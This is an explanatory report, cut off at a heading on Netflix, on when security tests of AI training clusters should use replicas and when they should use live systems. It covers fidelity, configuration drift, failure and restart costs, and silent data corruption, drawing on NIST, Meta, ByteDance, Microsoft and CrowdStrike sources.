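# Replica environments and live systems in security tests of AI training clusters

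## What a security test needs from its environment

A security test is an attack that the owner of a computer system permits in order to find weaknesses before somebody hostile does. The attackers, called the red team, may be people or AI agents. The defenders are the staff who monitor the system and respond to attacks. To find out whether outsiders could steal a model or sabotage its training, an AI developer can have the red team attack its training cluster, which is the linked chips, network, storage and control software used to train the model. This is a live test if the cluster is doing its real work at the time. The developer can also build a replica, which is a copy or approximation of the cluster, for the red team to attack in place of the original.

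A replica can crash without disrupting a training run, but results from the replica may not hold on the live system. Whether they do depends on how much of the live system the replica copies and on what the testers want to find out.

### The parts of a training cluster

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic of training. Fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network joins the racks, because the chips must constantly exchange partial results. The storage zone holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state from which it can restart. The access zone is where staff log in and data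 enters and leaves. The management zone contains the job scheduler, which assigns work to machines, and the systems that control identities, settings and logs. The security operations centre, where the defenders work, is responsible for much of the monitoring in this zone.

Guo and Tomlinson name model theft, data theft and data poisoning as major threats. A model thief wants the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A saboteur might poison the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend, or might stop the training run. Stopping a run may take little effort, since Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that the failure of a single node (one server in the cluster) can cascade and halt a run of several weeks. An attacker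 could plausibly pass off sabotage as one of these routine failures.

How far an intruder can get from a first foothold depends heavily on the system's settings. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, an earlier NIST guide to supercomputers, warn that root access (full administrative control) on one compute node may amount to root access on every machine in the system, depending on its configuration. A rogue machine that mounts the shared file system controls all the data on it. The direct memory transfers that make these machines fast can bypass the operating system's kernel and its protections. A red team that practised on a copy of an ordinary office network would encounter very few of these conditions.

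### Kinds of replica

A staging environment is a smaller copy of a production system where engineers try changes before release. For a training cluster, it might be one rack of the same servers, where a new network driver runs for a few days before the operator installs it everywhere else.

A digital twin is a software model of a particular system that is kept up to date with data from that system. *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins* (Eckhart, Ekelhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of an automated mixing process at a chemical plant. The twin can contain virtual versions of the controllers and the operators' screens, a virtual network between them, and a mathematical model of the mixing. Readings from the plant update the twin's state to match the real process.

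A cyber range is an isolated network for practising attack and defence, often with simulated users and traffic. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes a range exercise for junior analysts at a commercial security operations centre. Researchers tried out a redesigned version with 144 trainees from cybersecurity courses at two universities.

A testbed is a physical installation, often scaled down, with real controllers or machines. One arrangement, called hardware-in-the-loop, connects a real industrial controller to a simulated plant, so that the controller opens and closes simulated valves.

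Authors use "digital twin" and "testbed" inconsistently. Eckhart and colleagues complain that "digital twin" remains vague, and *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (Ani, Watson and colleagues, 2019) counts pure software models as testbeds too. For a security test, the label matters less than whether each component of the replica is simulated or emulated.

A simulation reproduces a system's behaviour with a model. For example, a program might compute how long a message would take to cross a network without any real network software handling the message. An emulation runs the real software on substitute hardware, such as a router's actual operating system inside a virtual machine. *The Dos and Don'ts of Industrial Network Simulation* (2019) notes that people often swap the two terms, and distinguishes them differently: simulation mimics a system's states, while emulation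 reproduces its behaviour. A 2013 survey of cyber ranges by Davis and Magrath, summarised in *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017), defines emulation by its use of real software. That definition is more useful for security because an exploit works on a flaw in particular code, and a replica that contains only a model of that code has the flaw only if the modeller put it there.

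Emulation also varies in realism. A container isolates programs but shares its host's kernel. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, and full hardware virtualisation can also boot the manufacturer's own firmware, the low-level software stored in a device. Full hardware virtualisation is more realistic but slower. According to *COHORT* (2026), a paper on replaying attacks on emulated networks, it is the only one of the three that shows how a defence would behave on production equipment.

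More realism does not always make a test more useful. *Automated Discovery for Emulytics* (2020) describes an emulated copy of SCinet 2016, a conference network. The researchers represented every device as a container with a fixed address, the simplest option. They could have used virtual machines running the real devices' operating systems, but thought this might not help someone who only wanted to study a firewall between the registration network and the Wi-Fi devices. They had compared the copy with network diagrams through an intermediate model, and wrote that claims about the real network would need a more rigorous check.

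Davis and Magrath's survey also includes a category called the overlay, in which experiments share live production hardware. A test in a reserved part of a working cluster would be an overlay. It gives the red team the real switches and firmware, but the team can also disturb the real training run, so an overlay is not a replica.

### Five parts of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a replica matches the original in the respects that matter to a given test. Ani and colleagues point out that a set-up can be valid for one objective but not for another. Eckhart and colleagues break fidelity into measurable properties such as completeness, accuracy and timing. These suit a software model of a machine, but they don't cover staff, whose actions determine whether many attacks succeed. For a security test, it is more useful to ask which parts of the original the replica reproduces: hardware and software,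 configuration, scale and traffic, people, and monitoring and response.

To match the live cluster's hardware and software, a test environment needs the same chips, firmware, drivers and operating systems, in the same versions. This includes parts that few people look at, such as the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server that lets administrators control the server remotely.

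Configuration is everything the operator has set, including accounts, permissions, firewall rules, network routes and passwords left in scripts. Two systems that start out alike become different as engineers change each one separately, which is called configuration drift. Guo and colleagues describe supercomputers on which an automated process regularly compares every node with a central database and corrects any differences. A replica outside that process isn't corrected, so it will probably drift from the live system faster than the nodes drift from one another.

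Scale and traffic covers the number of machines and the load on them. Training sends bursts of data across the network as accelerators synchronise, and frequent checkpoints add large writes to storage. If a red team copies a set of weights from storage to another machine, the transfer is the most conspicuous activity on an idle replica but may not be on a busy cluster.

"People" includes everyone whose behavior an attack could exploit or encounter, such as a researcher who shares a login, an administrator who approves a request late on a Friday, or an analyst with forty other alerts open. "Monitoring and response" covers the sensors, logs and alert rules, and the procedures staff follow after an alert. Le recommends measuring each stage of monitoring and response separately, because a system can log and detect an attack without an alert reaching an analyst.

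| What the testers want to know | Parts of fidelity the answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Does this exploit work on this firmware? | Hardware and software |
| Can an ordinary researcher's account read the checkpoints? | Configuration |
| Does root on one node give root on the others? | Hardware and software; configuration |
| Would a run recover if one node began to send corrupted results? | Hardware and software; configuration; scale and traffic |
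| Would an alert pick out the copying of weights from normal traffic? | Configuration; scale and traffic; monitoring and response |
| Would the help desk reset a password for a plausible stranger? | People |
| Would the night shift notice? | People; monitoring and response |

A developer can settle the firmware question on a single server of the right model, with no one monitoring it. The night-shift question is much harder to move to a replica, because the alert has to fire and then a person with no particular reason to expect an attack has to take it seriously. Students on a cyber range, or the developer's own analysts during an exercise they know about, do have reason to expect an attack, even if their screens are identical to the night shift's.

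### How a replica misleads

A replica may lack a weakness that the live system has, and a red team testing the replica would then miss it. Suppose an administrator gives a contractor broad access to the live cluster to fix an urgent fault and then forgets to withdraw it. A staging environment that engineers build from the official template will not contain that account. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) says that test and production environments usually differ, and that testers who use the test environment can miss vulnerabilities as a result. Eckhart and colleagues raise the same concern about digital twins, where a mismatch can produce a false sense of assurance.

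A replica may also have a weakness that the live system lacks. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres could limit how fast data passes through their gateways. If the live cluster has such a limit and the replica does not, the red team will copy the weights out at full speed and report a weakness that exists only in the replica.

A false finding is easier to catch than a missed weakness. Once the red team reports a finding, the developer can check it against the live gateway's settings, and NIST notes that reviewing documents, rules and logs typically has no effect on the running system. A missed weakness produces no report, so nobody knows where to look. A successful attack on a replica is therefore usually better evidence than a failed one, which may have failed only because the builders left something out of the replica.

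Nobody seems to know how common either error is. The remedy is validation, checking a replica's results against measurements from the real system, but it is rare. Of the 41 papers on industrial security testbeds that Ani and colleagues reviewed, 56% mentioned no evaluation of the testbed. Le, reviewing security research more broadly, has only limited confidence that testbed results transfer to production, because researchers seldom make fidelity claims that anyone could prove wrong. For example, "Our replica closely resembles the cluster" is too vague to disprove. An engineer could check a more specific claim, such as "Our replica runs the firmware versions that were on the live nodes on 1 June, copies their access rules from the same date, carries no training traffic and has no defenders", from which readers can also see which questions the replica cannot answer. Le considers it more important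 to list what the testbed does not reproduce than what it does.

### What a live test costs

The most obvious risk of a security test is disruption. NIST warns that a system may halt unexpectedly whenever a tester interacts with it directly, and that experienced penetration testers (specialists who imitate real attackers) can reduce this risk but never remove it. On a training cluster, a test could halt a run that has been going for weeks. A checkpoint limits how much work is lost, but thousands of accelerators may sit idle until the run restarts.

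Organisations try to avoid the disruption by forbidding certain tools, confining tests to certain hours, or telling the red team to stop before a step that would do damage. *Testing Production Systems Safely*, which draws on penetration testers' experience, describes three sorts of precaution: careful choice of test cases and techniques, partial isolation of subsystems, and organisational measures. These precautions are sensible, but real attackers don't observe them. A red team that may not touch the job scheduler learns nothing about attacks on it, and the more of the cluster the operator isolates, the less the test resembles an attack on the cluster as it normally runs. A live test can therefore miss weaknesses too, although the operator at least knows what was off limits.

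US government bodies take different positions on this trade-off. The General Services Administration's internal guide, *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), has required since 2012 that penetration tests run against production systems, so that they reflect the risks of the system under review. NIST leaves the choice to case-by-case judgement. Under its approach, an attack that is likely to take a system down should probably go to a non-production copy, and testers should also consider how closely the copy can match the production system and whether the test could expose sensitive data. NIST's approach looks like the better starting point for a training cluster, if only because the questions in the table differ too much for a single rule to suit every test.

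A live test can also be kept secret from the defenders. Management approves it, and a control team of a few insiders manages the risks and can stop it. NIST considers covert tests a better indication of everyday security than announced ones, because the administrators are not on heightened alert. Covert tests are also slower, riskier and more expensive. The red team must limit its scans to avoid detection. Because it aims to show what damage an intruder could do, it normally gets in through the most basic flaws it can find and leaves many others undiscovered.

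## What a live test could interrupt on a training cluster

Machines in training clusters often fail, and the operators' software usually restarts the run within minutes. A live test that crashes one more machine therefore does little harm. The red team could do far more damage by breaking something that all the machines share, or by corrupting the run without stopping it.

### Why one machine can hold up thousands

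Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning that all the GPUs go through each step together. In each step, groups of GPUs process different batches of data and compute gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the model's errors. The groups add their gradients together over the network, and the next step can't begin until every GPU has used the total to update its share of the weights. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average step time of about 20 seconds in Meta's largest jobs.

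If a GPU fails during a step, the others wait for results that never arrive. The communication software typically sets its list of participants at startup and cannot drop one later, so the operator has to restart every process from the last checkpoint, including those on healthy machines.

A machine that slows down without failing also holds up the rest. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a single slow GPU can slow thousands of others. Such faults are harder to detect than crashes, according to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for training clusters. They can also occur without broken hardware. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for keeping training going through interruptions, cites measurements in which background tasks and network anomalies slowed training by about 35% on average. A red team's scanner running on a compute node is also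 a background task, so it could slow training too.

### From fault to restart

Recovery starts when a person or program notices the fault. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report that faults with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and another 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. A hang is harder to detect because the job may write nothing to its logs until the communication software times out after 30 or 60 minutes. Engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing a hang manually. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has since automated much of this work. Its system checks network cards and switches every 30 seconds and the operating system every two seconds.

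Next, the operator replaces the machine if necessary, though restarting the job on the same hardware is often enough. *Leto* (2026), a paper on such restarts, cites evidence that they resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Most operators keep spare machines for when one must be replaced. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on 480 GPUs, with four spare servers beside the 60 in use. After each hardware failure, the team swapped in a spare and relaunched the job. At Meta's scale, returning all the GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requesting a new set can take five minutes, and standby machines cut most of that delay.

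The GPUs then have to reconnect with one another. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds for this with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, using software that Meta had already tuned. *FFTrainer* (2025), another paper on faster recovery, quotes an older measurement of 1,000 seconds for only 2,048 GPUs. The machines then load the checkpoint, which can be terabytes in size, and resume training. The first training step can take several minutes because the software has to compile code and fetch data in advance. The whole restart took up to 10 minutes at Meta with about 100,000 GPUs, and often more than 10 minutes at ByteDance with about 10,000.

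Finally, the cluster repeats the work it had done since the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues write a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. Saving more often would leave less work to repeat, but checkpoint writes already saturated the storage network for short periods during the Llama 3 run. ByteDance avoids most of the repeated work by copying the state of the run into the memory of other machines at every step, which slows training by less than 1%.

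### How often runs already fail

The best-known failure statistics come from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B, which used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Meta's engineers attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The run still spent over 90% of its time on useful training, because automation handled nearly all the interruptions and only three required significant manual intervention.

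On a later, recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The Llama 3 figures work out higher, at about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server and all of them in use throughout. Small clusters can go days without a failure. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster with 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs.

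| Training run | GPUs | Interruptions | Time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 17 failures in 55 days | Not given here |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month run | 9,600 | 175 incidents, 20 of them code or data changes | Up to 97% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | About 32,000 | About 9 a day | 95–97% |
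| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with partial restarts |

Estimates of the time between failures on a 100,000-GPU cluster vary. If its servers failed as often as those in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, the cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, not every 18. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of about 30 minutes. *MCCL* gives a similar figure for network link failures alone, even if each link lasted five years on average.

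Full restarts become unworkable at Meta's estimated failure rate. If a cluster fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, it trains for only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44% of the time, and some of that time goes to repeating work. Meta therefore divided the GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192 and restarted only the group with the fault while the other 11 kept training. When engineers deliberately killed one group in a 98,000-GPU experiment, the whole cluster stalled for about three minutes in total.

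### What a crash costs

The cost of idle chips after a crash is roughly:

**loss = number of chips × price per chip-hour × (half the checkpoint interval + restart time)**

The formula uses half the checkpoint interval because a fault at a random moment falls, on average, midway between two checkpoints. A test that starts just after a checkpoint avoids most of this lost work. Restart time here runs from the fault until training resumes, so it includes the time taken to notice and locate the problem.

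EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, according to an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the transaction price, 100,000 GPUs cost $274,000 an hour. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 30 minutes to restart, a crash wastes 45 minutes on average, or about $206,000. A full-day outage costs about $6.6 million.

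| Event on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs | Training time lost | Cost at $2.74 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 12 restarts while the others continue | About 3.6 minutes | $16,000 |
| Whole job restarts in 10 minutes | 25 minutes | $114,000 |
| Whole job restarts in 30 minutes | 45 minutes | $206,000 |
| Outage of a full day | 24 hours | $6.6 million |
| Operator discards a week of training | 7 days | $46 million |

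The first row uses Meta's stall time and also counts the work the missing group would have done during the seven minutes when the other 11 groups train without it. The next two rows assume a checkpoint every 30 minutes.

The 45-minute loss can't be typical of a cluster this size, because a run that failed every 18 to 50 minutes and lost 45 minutes each time would barely advance. An operator that trains on 100,000 GPUs must already have greatly cut the time lost to routine faults, so the $206,000 figure is better read as the cost of an unusual fault that automation can't handle. A routine fault probably costs closer to the amount in the first row.

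Rental prices are also only a rough guide to what an hour of training is worth to the developer. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents moved in the opposite direction this year from the price of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to charge for their models' output. A developer that could have used the idle chips to serve customers might therefore value the lost hour differently from its rental price. Newer chips will also have different prices.

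### One machine or a shared system

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that fails every 18 to 50 minutes has 29 to 80 failures a day. If a live test crashes one more machine, it adds 1% to 3% to that day's total. The operator already has spares, restart software and fresh checkpoints for such failures, so it can treat the crash as routine. Failures already interrupt the run so often that the risk of another interruption is not a good reason for a developer to refuse all live tests.

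Meta's own reliability tests support this. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into dozens of jobs, each using hundreds of GPUs, to test a diagnostic tool, which found the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. They also ran the 98,000-GPU experiment, in which the initial stall after the group's failure lasted about twice as long as they expected. Half of the excess came from a bug and half from equipment that prevents sudden changes in power consumption, which reacted when all 98,000 GPUs stopped at once. Tests on a few hundred GPUs would probably not have triggered that equipment.

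The reassuring calculation depends on faults hitting one machine at a time. Wan and colleagues observe that machine failures are typically independent and that several machines extremely rarely fail at once, so they keep four spare machines for a job with 1,024. A failed switch is a known exception that can take out 32 machines together, and they plan for this in less than 1% of cases.

Unlike a random hardware fault, a driver flaw that a red team finds on one server is present on every server with the same driver. If the exploit sometimes crashes the machine and a script runs it on 40 servers, the test could use up the cluster's spare servers. A limit on how many machines the red team may touch at one time therefore matters more than a limit on the total.

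Shared systems are a different matter again, because spare servers cannot replace them. Four are especially important on a training cluster:

- **Network fabric.** All the GPUs exchange gradients through it. Wan and colleagues list faults in the software that manages InfiniBand switches, a common type of high-speed network, among the causes of hung jobs.
- **Storage.** A storage failure can stop the run, and it can also cut off the checkpoints needed to restart it. Wan and colleagues counted 1,104 errors in ByteDance's remote file system over three months, across all its training jobs. They keep copies of checkpoints on the training machines partly for this reason.
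- **Scheduler.** The cluster may need it to start a replacement job, so a broken scheduler can turn a short interruption into a long one. It may also serve other jobs. Meta's schedules training across the company's data centres worldwide.
- **Identity system.** If machines and staff cannot prove who they are, jobs may fail to read their data, and engineers may be unable to log in to fix them.

ByteDance's statistics give some idea of how common such faults are. Of roughly 55,000 incidents in three months, about 7% were InfiniBand errors, file-system errors or failures of external services. Many of these could still have begun in one machine, for instance with a bad network card. The statistics have no category for identity systems, so the danger there can only be inferred from how clusters work.

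The day-long outage in the table is also an assumption. In ByteDance's two large production runs, unproductive time stayed within 50 minutes. But a security test can revoke thousands of credentials or delete the scheduler's database, which hardware failures rarely cause, and recovery software designed for broken GPUs may not help.

A live test that halts an entire training job can also strain the power grid, even if the testers did not plan for it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when tens of thousands of GPUs stop or start together, a data centre's power consumption can jump or drop by tens of megawatts, enough to stretch the limits of the grid.

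Some of the shared software can be tested without the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues built an emulator that runs the training program on ordinary processors, with stand-ins for the GPU parts. It tests the scheduler, storage and logging at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. In the emulator, the service that determines which groups are healthy took 9 seconds to respond. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was available, then measured the same delay on the GPUs. This is an unusually clear example of a replica's result holding on the live system. But the emulator was built to find bugs rather than intruders, and it can't reveal faults in the GPU code it leaves out.

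### Silent corruption

The faults described so far are noticeable because they stop or slow the run. In silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error. The cluster sums the gradients from all its machines, so one bad gradient can alter the weights on every machine in the next update, and it is hard to tell from the sum where the error began.

Silent corruption occurs regularly in large training runs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, cites a Google estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption. In Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, numerical faults of this broad type caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers.

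Finding the server can be slow. The investigations at Meta took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values, and engineers used their position in the model to trace the machine that held them. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind another fault. Nvidia's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such cases at ByteDance.

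When other checks fail, ByteDance replays a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines. With 24 machines, for example, it might test six groups of four and find that one group gives bad results. It then sorts the machines into six different groups and tests again. The only machine in both failing groups is the faulty one. The method assumes a single faulty machine, which Wan and colleagues say is the usual case. A saboteur who controlled several machines could make that assumption false.

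Corruption is easiest to notice when it is large. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some faults caused sudden jumps in the loss, the measure of the model's error, while others could be mistaken for harmless numerical noise. In experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, recomputing the latest step repaired the damage effectively if a detector caught it in time. The detector in *TrainSDC* (2026) raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, but it missed many small errors. On a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, it caught 86% of faults that altered 100,000 numbers but only 43% of those that altered ten.

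Errors that don't show up in the loss curve may still matter. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on faulty machines, which a cloud provider had removed from service, with models trained on healthy ones. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, yet they could lead a model to different final weights. This doesn't show that small errors make a model worse, but it does mean that a smooth loss curve is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

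Checkpoints offer much less protection here than after a crash, since every checkpoint saved after the corruption began may contain it. The operator has to go back to the last clean one. In the formula, the time since that checkpoint replaces half the checkpoint interval, and it could be far longer than 15 minutes. If the corruption went unnoticed for a week and the operator had to discard that week's work, the cost would be the $46 million in the table's last row.

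Weeks of training could be lost this way, but the investigations at Meta and ByteDance found the cause within hours or days of someone suspecting a fault. It is harder to establish how long the corruption had been there before that, and errors that nobody noticed don't appear in any statistics.

Tampering with the data, gradients or checkpoints of a live run is much riskier for a red team than crashing a server, because a mistake could affect the finished model and the developer might be unable to prove afterwards that it hadn't. The testers would at least need a checkpoint from before the test that they knew was clean and that the red team could not reach.

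### Costs outside the formula

The formula counts only idle and wasted chip time. A day's outage also delays the model by about a day, unless the developer can make up the time. If customers or competitors are waiting, that delay could cost more than the lost chip time, though a general figure would be hard to estimate. For a crash that sets the run back 45 minutes, the delay hardly matters.

A live test can also take up engineers' time, and the less familiar the fault looks, the more time it takes. Automation handles a dead GPU, but specialists can spend days on a strange numerical error, even if the red team caused it and could have explained it quickly.

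Of the disruptions a live test could cause, developers seem most likely to underestimate confusion between the test's effects and real faults. Wan and colleagues describe a similar problem with software updates. When a run fails just after engineers have installed new code, it is hard to tell whether the code or the hardware caused the failure. A diagnostic tool that ByteDance ran to check its GPUs removed a setting that fixed their clock speed, and training slowed down until engineers traced the cause. A red team's tools have had far less testing on training clusters than a manufacturer's diagnostics, and they could easily have similar side effects.

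Recovery software can also distort the results of a security test. When a job at ByteDance hangs, the recovery system may remove a whole group of machines, typically eight, although only one or two are faulty. If a red team's program caused the hang, the system could expel the red team by accident. The test report might then credit the defenders with stopping an attack they never saw. A routine reset of the removed machines could also erase any evidence of what happened.

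A log of the time and target of everything the red team does would settle most of these questions. In an announced test, the engineers on duty can check the log as soon as something breaks. In a secret test, they don't know the log exists, so the control team has to watch for unexplained faults and decide how long to let the engineers search for a cause before telling them about the test.

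## Emulated networks and tests in production at large data centres

Large cloud operators run the systems that most resemble training clusters. Microsoft tests changes on a copy of its network, while Netflix and Meta deliberately break or disconnect parts of the systems that serve their users. These companies were mostly worried about accidents rather than attackers, but like a red team, they had to choose between testing a copy and testing the real system.

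### Microsoft's emulated network

Microsoft's tool, CrystalNet, runs the real software of switches and routers on virtual machines. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *CrystalNet*, sorted roughly a hundred serious network incidents from a two-year period by cause:

| Cause | Share of incidents | Can an emulator reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 36% | Yes |
| Hardware failures | 29% | No |
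| Configuration errors | 27% | Yes |
| Human errors, such as typing mistakes | 6% | Yes |
| Unidentified | 2% | Unknown |

An emulator could therefore have exposed at most about 69% of the incidents in advance. The real figure would be lower, because engineers see a bug only if they try the operation that triggers it.

Liu and colleagues ran the vendors' own software because a model of it might behave differently. In their example, routers from two vendors used different methods to merge several address ranges into a single announcement. One vendor's route therefore looked shorter, and a third router sent all the traffic along it. Someone who wrote a model from the published standards could easily have missed the difference.

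An emulation works roughly as follows:

1. CrystalNet copies the network's layout, the configuration of each device and the routes that arrive from outside.
2. It starts a set of virtual machines in the cloud and loads each device's software and production configuration into them.
3. It connects the emulated devices with virtual links, which look like ordinary network ports to the switch software.
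4. It places simple stand-ins around the edge for the devices it has left out.
5. Engineers log in with their usual tools, make the change they are planning and check where traffic would go.

The edge of the emulated network is the hardest part to get right. A stand-in there announces the routes its real counterpart had been announcing, and never reacts to changes. Suppose a test makes an emulated switch withdraw a route. The real neighbour might choose another path and announce it to another emulated switch, but the stand-in does nothing, so the result is wrong. Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing an edge where no change that leaves the emulated area can come back. This is fairly easy in Microsoft's data centres, where switches are arranged in layers and the routing rules stop a route that has travelled down a layer from going back up. Engineers can therefore emulate the switches they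 want to test and the layers above them, and leave out most of the rest.

CrystalNet can emulate thousands of devices within minutes. Emulating one of Microsoft's largest data centres took about 500 virtual machines and cost around $100 an hour, far less than it costs to idle a large training cluster. Before moving traffic between data centres onto a new backbone network, engineers rehearsed the move on CrystalNet and found bugs in their own tools and scripts.

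The emulator costs little because it leaves out parts of the real network. It has no switch chips, so it can't show how they fail. It also doesn't reproduce link speeds, delays or the full traffic load, and faults that depend on exact timing may not appear. Engineers can attach some real switches to the emulation, which restores part of the hardware but not the load. A red team could use an emulator like this to check configuration, such as whether a researcher's workstation can reach the checkpoints, but not to test anything that depends on traffic.

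### How a copy becomes out of date

CrystalNet's copy is most accurate when it is made, and becomes outdated as the live network's configuration changes. *Robotron*, a paper on the system that manages Facebook's network, shows how frequent such changes can be. Over three months, each device in the backbone, which links the data centres, received about 12 configuration changes a week, averaging 157 lines each. Devices in data centres and at the network's outer sites each received about 2.5 changes a week, but these averaged 738 lines.

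An operator can send planned changes like these to the replica automatically, but unrecorded changes are harder to copy. Many operators now describe their systems in files, and a program such as Terraform builds the systems from them. This practice, called infrastructure as code, should make it easy to build a replica from the same files, provided the files match the live system. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, learned from interviews with a major cloud provider that engineers often change the live system directly to fix an outage quickly, try out performance settings, or switch on extra logging while they look for a bug. The files no longer match the live system if nobody adds these changes to them.

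Two systems can also differ from the start. *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting drift with AI agents, describes bugs that leave a new resource with missing or incorrect settings without triggering an error.

The replica can also differ from the live cluster for more mundane reasons. An update might reach half of the live machines before anyone applies it to the replica. A team might get a firewall exception to meet a deadline. Or a certificate might expire on the replica, where nobody depends on it. An attack that needs the service using that certificate would then fail on the replica but work on the live cluster.

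Measured rates of drift are hard to find. *Demo* (2026), a short paper on a tool called tfdrift, cites industry data that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week. This figure suggests drift is common but doesn't measure how many settings change or how many of those changes would help an attacker. The Facebook figures are more reliable, but they include all changes, most of which were presumably intended.

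The usual way to keep a replica consistent with the live system is to generate both from one source and compare them automatically. Robotron generates a "golden" configuration for each network device. When someone changes a device, the device sends a log message. Robotron then fetches the running configuration, compares it with the golden one and notifies engineers of any difference, typically within minutes. A developer could run the same comparison on a replica's switches.

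A common source doesn't help if people deploy old output from it. At Facebook, one engineer generated new switch configurations to add a rack, but didn't install them. A few days later, a colleague changed the design. The first engineer didn't know about the change, installed the old configurations and cut off a few racks. Facebook's engineers also sometimes bypass Robotron because of bugs, unfamiliarity with it or an urgent change that it doesn't support. The company chose to monitor these manual changes instead of blocking them, since engineers need a fallback in an emergency.

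Automatic comparison has a more serious gap for security. Terraform can detect changes to a virtual machine it manages, but not a new subnet (a section of the network) that someone has created by hand. Red teams hope to find forgotten additions like this. Yang and colleagues look for them in the cloud provider's logs, which record changes however engineers make them, and have an AI agent update the files to match. On 372 test cases, the agent succeeded 80% of the time on its first attempt and up to 97% within three attempts. The researchers created these changes themselves, so the results measure how well the agent handles drift but not how much drift there is.

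A red team can also use the list of differences to decide where to start looking for weaknesses, because an unrecorded change on the live cluster may never have had a security review.

### CrowdStrike's tests and the missing field

Tests on even a perfectly matched copy give wrong results if the inputs are unrealistic. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. This was a reliability failure, not an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the company and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not exploit the bug.

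The update was for Falcon, which looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. Falcon's sensor, which runs on each computer, compares activity there with patterns that CrowdStrike sends out. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of pattern introduced in February 2024. The definition of the new type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

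The mismatch did no harm at first because of wildcards. A wildcard in a field accepts any value, so the sensor never has to read the value. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. The new pattern type also passed a stress test on various operating systems. The first few patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard in that field, and they worked.

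One of the patterns in the July update required a specific value in field 21. CrowdStrike's validation program approved it because the program was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values. The sensor supplied only 20, so when it tried to read the twenty-first, it read memory beyond the end of the list. This part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so the whole computer crashed.

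CrowdStrike's tests missed the bug because none of them used a specific value in the last field. A more realistic test environment would not have helped, since even a perfect copy of a customer's computer would have passed the same tests, as customers' real computers did for months. CrowdStrike has since added a test with a specific value for every field, along with a check that the sensor never reads past the end of the list. It also now releases these updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines, which would not have prevented the bug but could have confined the crashes to that group.

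A red team could make the same mistake on a replica of a training cluster. If the replica only runs a small demonstration job from one test account, much of the software that handles the real job's unusual options will never run, and the red team won't find the flaws in it. Copying the real job's settings and file formats, without the weights, would improve the replica with little effort.

### Netflix's experiments on its customers

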